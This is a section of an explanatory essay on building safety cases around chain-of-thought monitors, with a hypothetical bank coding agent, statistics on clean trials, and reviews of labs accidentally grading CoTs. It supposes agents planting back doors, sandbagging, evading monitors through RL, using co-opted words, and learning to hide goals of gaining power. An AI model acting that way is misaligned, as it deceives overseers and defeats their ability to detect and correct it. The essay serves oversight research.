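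## What each category means for a safety case

A monitor can do well in tests and still fail to make a model safe to use, because the tests may not resemble the real work or nobody may act on the alarms. A safety case addresses such questions together in one document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that using a system in a particular setting is safe enough.

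A safety case might claim that a lift can safely carry eight people. The argument is that the cable can hold ten times their weight, and the evidence is a test in which it did. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is correct. For example, the cable in the test may have been new, while the one in the building has been rusting for years.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. A later OpenAI study calls monitorability a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments could eventually use such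 documents to check whether companies comply with regulation.

### A published sketch

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes four ways developers can argue that a model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the company's controls would stop it, the model can be trusted not to try, or another trusted AI vouches for it. Companies have mostly relied on inability, which gets harder to argue as models improve.

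Schulz's sketch combines inability with control. Its example is a model copying itself to an outside server. The developer first shows that the model can't do this without a CoT, then shows that a monitor would catch the reasoning if the model did use a CoT. The sketch covers only this danger. If a model could cause a catastrophe in some way that needs no readable reasoning, the developer has to deal with that separately.

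Testing a model without its CoT can overestimate or underestimate its capabilities. A model that can't write in its reasoning channel may do its working in the answer instead, which makes it look more capable than it is. It may also look less capable than it is if the researchers didn't give it filler tokens to calculate with, or if it failed on purpose (sandbagging).

Schulz recommends testing the monitor with a method from Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues, who gave models more and more help in hiding their reasoning. They explained the monitoring setup, suggested strategies, provided private space for planning, searched automatically for better strategies, and finally trained a model with RL against the monitor. With enough RL, the model evaded the monitor completely. Schulz argues that a case based on control fails if any prompt lets the model evade its monitor. A widely used model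 will probably encounter descriptions of such strategies, including the research papers that tested them.

### An argument that a bank might rely on

Suppose a bank wants to use a coding agent on its payment software. The developer claims that the agent can't plant a working back door, meaning a hidden flaw that lets an intruder in later, without writing reasoning that a monitor would catch. The argument has four steps:

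1. The agent can't plant a working back door without writing any reasoning.
2. When it does write reasoning, it needs the sentences that give the plan away, and their words mean what the monitor takes them to mean. **(This step depends on the category of the text.)**
3. The monitor flags those sentences.
4. The bank stops the agent before the code goes live.

Step 2 is easy to overlook because the other steps can have excellent test results even if it is false. An agent that fails without reasoning might succeed with a page of innocent-looking notes on how the payment code works.

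If the monitor depends on a by-product, this step of the safety case can fail. In the tests, the developer tells the agent to plant a back door, and the agent generally restates its instructions. Nearly every CoT therefore contains "the user wants a hidden flaw", and the monitor catches 98% of the attempts. That sentence doesn't help the agent write the flaw. If the agent decided on its own to plant a back door, it would have no such instruction to restate, and the monitor might catch far fewer attempts.

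The developer could test how serious this is by using a version of the agent that learned to plant back doors in training, so that nothing in the prompt mentions them. If the monitor catches this version as often as the prompted one, and removing the sentences it flags makes the back doors fail, the step holds. A quicker first check is to delete the restated instruction from the saved CoTs and run the monitor on them again.

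A vestige is more dangerous because it can produce perfect test results. Perhaps an earlier version of the agent could hide a flaw only if it first listed the lines a human reviewer would check. The current version no longer needs to write the list but still does, and the monitor catches it every time. An agent with a reason to omit the list could do so and still hide the flaw.

Here the developer needs an ablation. They resample the CoT without the list, keep resampling if the list reappears later in different wording, and count the back doors that work. If the success rate falls from 40% to almost zero, the agent still needs the list and the step holds. If it stays at 40%, more tests of the monitor won't help, and the developer has to find other revealing text that the agent does need or inspect the code.

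A co-opted word could pass that ablation. For example, an agent might start using "tidy" during RL for changes a reviewer won't notice. Removing the word would make the agent fail because it needs the word to keep track of its plan. That result looks reassuring, but the monitor would still interpret "tidy the login check" as routine cleanup.

Developmental evidence could expose the problem if the developer tracked what "tidy" refers to across checkpoints, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did with "watchers". The developer could then replace the word with its suspected plain-English meaning. If the agent behaves as before, the translation is probably right, and the developer can give it to the monitor and repeat the detection test. This repairs the step for "tidy", but other ordinary words may have shifted too, and it's hard to show that none have.

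Schulz says irrelevant reasoning in a CoT doesn't undermine the safety case. That is true if the monitor would do just as well without the irrelevant text. But in the cases of the restated instruction and the leftover list, the monitor did well because of text the agent could leave out.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the agent makes 300 attempts in testing and the monitor catches them all. If the monitor misses each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

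(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. So 300 clean trials still allow a miss rate of 1%. At that rate, an agent making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The ablation for step 2 needs its own trials. If 300 CoTs without the revealing text produce no working back doors, the upper bound on the success rate by that route is also 1%. An attempt could succeed by either route, so the two bounds add up to 2%, and the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

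Thirty runs of each of ten tasks are not 300 independent trials. If the result depends mostly on the task, they are closer to ten, and the upper bound is 26%. Extra trials don't help if the agent is sandbagging, because it may fail without its list in the tests but succeed without it at the bank.

### When a verdict expires

All these results describe one set of weights in one setup. More training can change whether a model needs a sentence, what the words mean, or whether it writes the sentence at all.

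Changing even one training setting may affect whether a model's CoT matches what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI used RL to train models on coding tasks with known loopholes, which they had told the models not to exploit. The models learned to exploit them anyway. The model's CoT matched what it did in the run without a penalty for moving away from the reference copy, but not in the run with the penalty. With only two runs, the difference could be due to chance, but a developer who had tested only one of the models would have no grounds for assuming that the other was the same.

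Bad verdicts can expire too, since the reward that Anwar and colleagues tested made hard-to-monitor models easier to monitor.

Distillation copies the wording of a CoT without necessarily copying the reasons for it. A step the old model needed may be only a habit in a more capable new one. A useless word may also become a cue the new model depends on, like "tally" in the earlier thought experiment.

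A new architecture can also undermine step 1. Schulz describes one experimental design that feeds the activations from the last layer back into the first without turning them into a token. Like Astra's recurrent depth, this lets a model do longer calculations before it writes anything, so a sentence that a standard Transformer would need may become optional. Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider such effects on monitorability when making training and deployment decisions.

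A developer should therefore retest after any of these changes:

- The company switches to a new base model. Better text prediction goes with more no-CoT capability, as draganover documents, even if the later training stays the same.
- The model goes through more RL or fine-tuning, including safety training, which seems to be where o3 picked up its loops.
- The training data includes reasoning from a different model.
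- The developers change the architecture, the length penalty or the penalty for moving away from the reference copy.
- The company replaces the monitor, changes the server setup or gives the model a new kind of work.
- CoTs suddenly get shorter, foreign words become much more common, or the company discovers that part of the reward depended on the CoT.

To save compute, a developer could run a few hundred ablations on a fixed set of tasks at each major checkpoint, and repeat the full tests if the results change or before the model gets more access. A few hundred ablations would reveal a large change but not a rare failure. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before continuing an RL run also implies testing during training, when developers can still return to an earlier checkpoint fairly easily.

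### OpenAI's accidental grading of CoTs

A safety case can also fail because the company is mistaken about how it trained the model. OpenAI had good reason to avoid rewarding or penalising its models for what they wrote in their CoTs. In its own experiments (*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, 2025), penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

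OpenAI later built a system to detect whether CoTs had been exposed to the reward, ran it on past training, and found that it had exposed some by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that some of the graders in OpenAI's RL training, which are language models whose scores help determine the reward, could read the CoTs of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses.

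OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably hadn't done much harm. Seeing the CoT had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on CoTs. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

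Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models. That figure is a personal judgement, not a calculated one.

The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without giving it up. Average scores would hardly change, because this would involve only 15 responses in a million (0.1% of 1.5%, though the review gives a figure ten times as high). The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed such admissions.

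OpenAI's comparison of graders wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a small effect. Graders that can't see the CoT might disagree with one another 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly, which could hide a 1% effect of seeing the CoT. The reviewer guesses that the whole RL run involved ten trillion tokens. If so, a 1% effect on 1.5% of those tokens would cover 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more RL than most published experiments on damage to monitorability have used.

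By biologists' standards, the repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant is the best of this evidence because it compares two training runs directly. But OpenAI used an average monitorability score to look for damage, and it didn't repeat the training of the Thinking model, for which CoT monitoring presumably matters more. The experiments with deliberate pressure are useful comparisons, but they measured properties such as how confident the CoT sounded, and admissions of bad intentions might disappear much faster.

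The most useful missing result is how often the model's CoTs mentioned such goals before and after the affected training. Looking only at the final model wouldn't help, because its CoTs would contain no such statements whether it never had the goals or had learned not to mention them. But if 3,000 independent CoTs from the checkpoint before that training contained none, the 3/n bound would put their rate below 0.1%. The reviewer thinks OpenAI's staff may already have read enough transcripts to know the rate, but the company hasn't published the count.

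80% seems reasonable for the risk of deploying these models, but the evidence is less informative about whether they have bad intentions. Even in the worrying scenario, the reviewer expects the CoT to reveal most attempts to cause damage, since the model would still need to reason about how to carry them out. In Schulz's terms, a safety case based on control would probably still hold, while one based on trusting the model would lose some of its support.

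This assessment also relies on OpenAI reporting its evidence fairly. OpenAI added important details to its post after the reviewer asked for them, but the reviewer says the post would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI had chosen its evidence to reassure readers.

Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one error exposed the CoT to training pressure in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. The same essay praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its CoTs free of this pressure, but OpenAI's investigation later showed that it had not.

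The essay suggests a good test, in which a company changes only the CoT in random training transcripts and sees whether the reward changes. Checking 100 transcripts would almost certainly reveal an error that affected 8% of them, but ruling out one that affected 0.01% would take about 30,000. Redwood's review of OpenAI's case also warns against concentrating on this error alone. Fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs, or rewards for the final answer that spill over into the reasoning, could easily have a larger effect on monitorability.

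### Does it matter where the text came from?

Someone could object that training history doesn't belong in a safety case, because two models with identical weights behave identically in the same setup, however their developers trained them. Similarly, a surgeon deciding whether to remove an appendix needs to know what it does now, not what it did for our distant ancestors. Schulz's sketch comes close to this view, since both of its parts are about what the present model can do.

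The usual argument for considering a feature's origin is that companies keep training their models, and the origin helps predict what more training will do to the feature. Suppose two agents write their plans in plain English and do 20 points worse if someone deletes the plans. One agent learned to write this way in RL, because plain plans earned more reward than shorthand. The other used shorthand throughout RL, because shorthand earned more, and learned plain English from fine-tuning afterwards. With more RL of the same kind, the first agent's plans will probably stay readable, but the second agent may go back to shorthand.

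The objector can fairly reply that a better test of the present models would show this too. The expected update depends on how much reward each wording earns now, so a developer could give both agents plain and shorthand plans and compare the results. This means a phrase's origin has no separate influence on future training. But nobody can run that comparison for every phrase in a CoT, and developers can use the history to choose which phrases are worth testing.

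A model's training history matters more when the concern is something the model has stopped writing. A CoT with no sign of bad intentions is reassuring if training ignored the CoT, but much less so if training penalised signs of bad intentions. Tests of the finished model may not distinguish these cases. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) therefore proposes that developers support four claims about the past and present before they continue building frontier models: training didn't give the model an incentive to subvert its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried to do so while working inside the company, and the developers would detect any reasoning about doing so.
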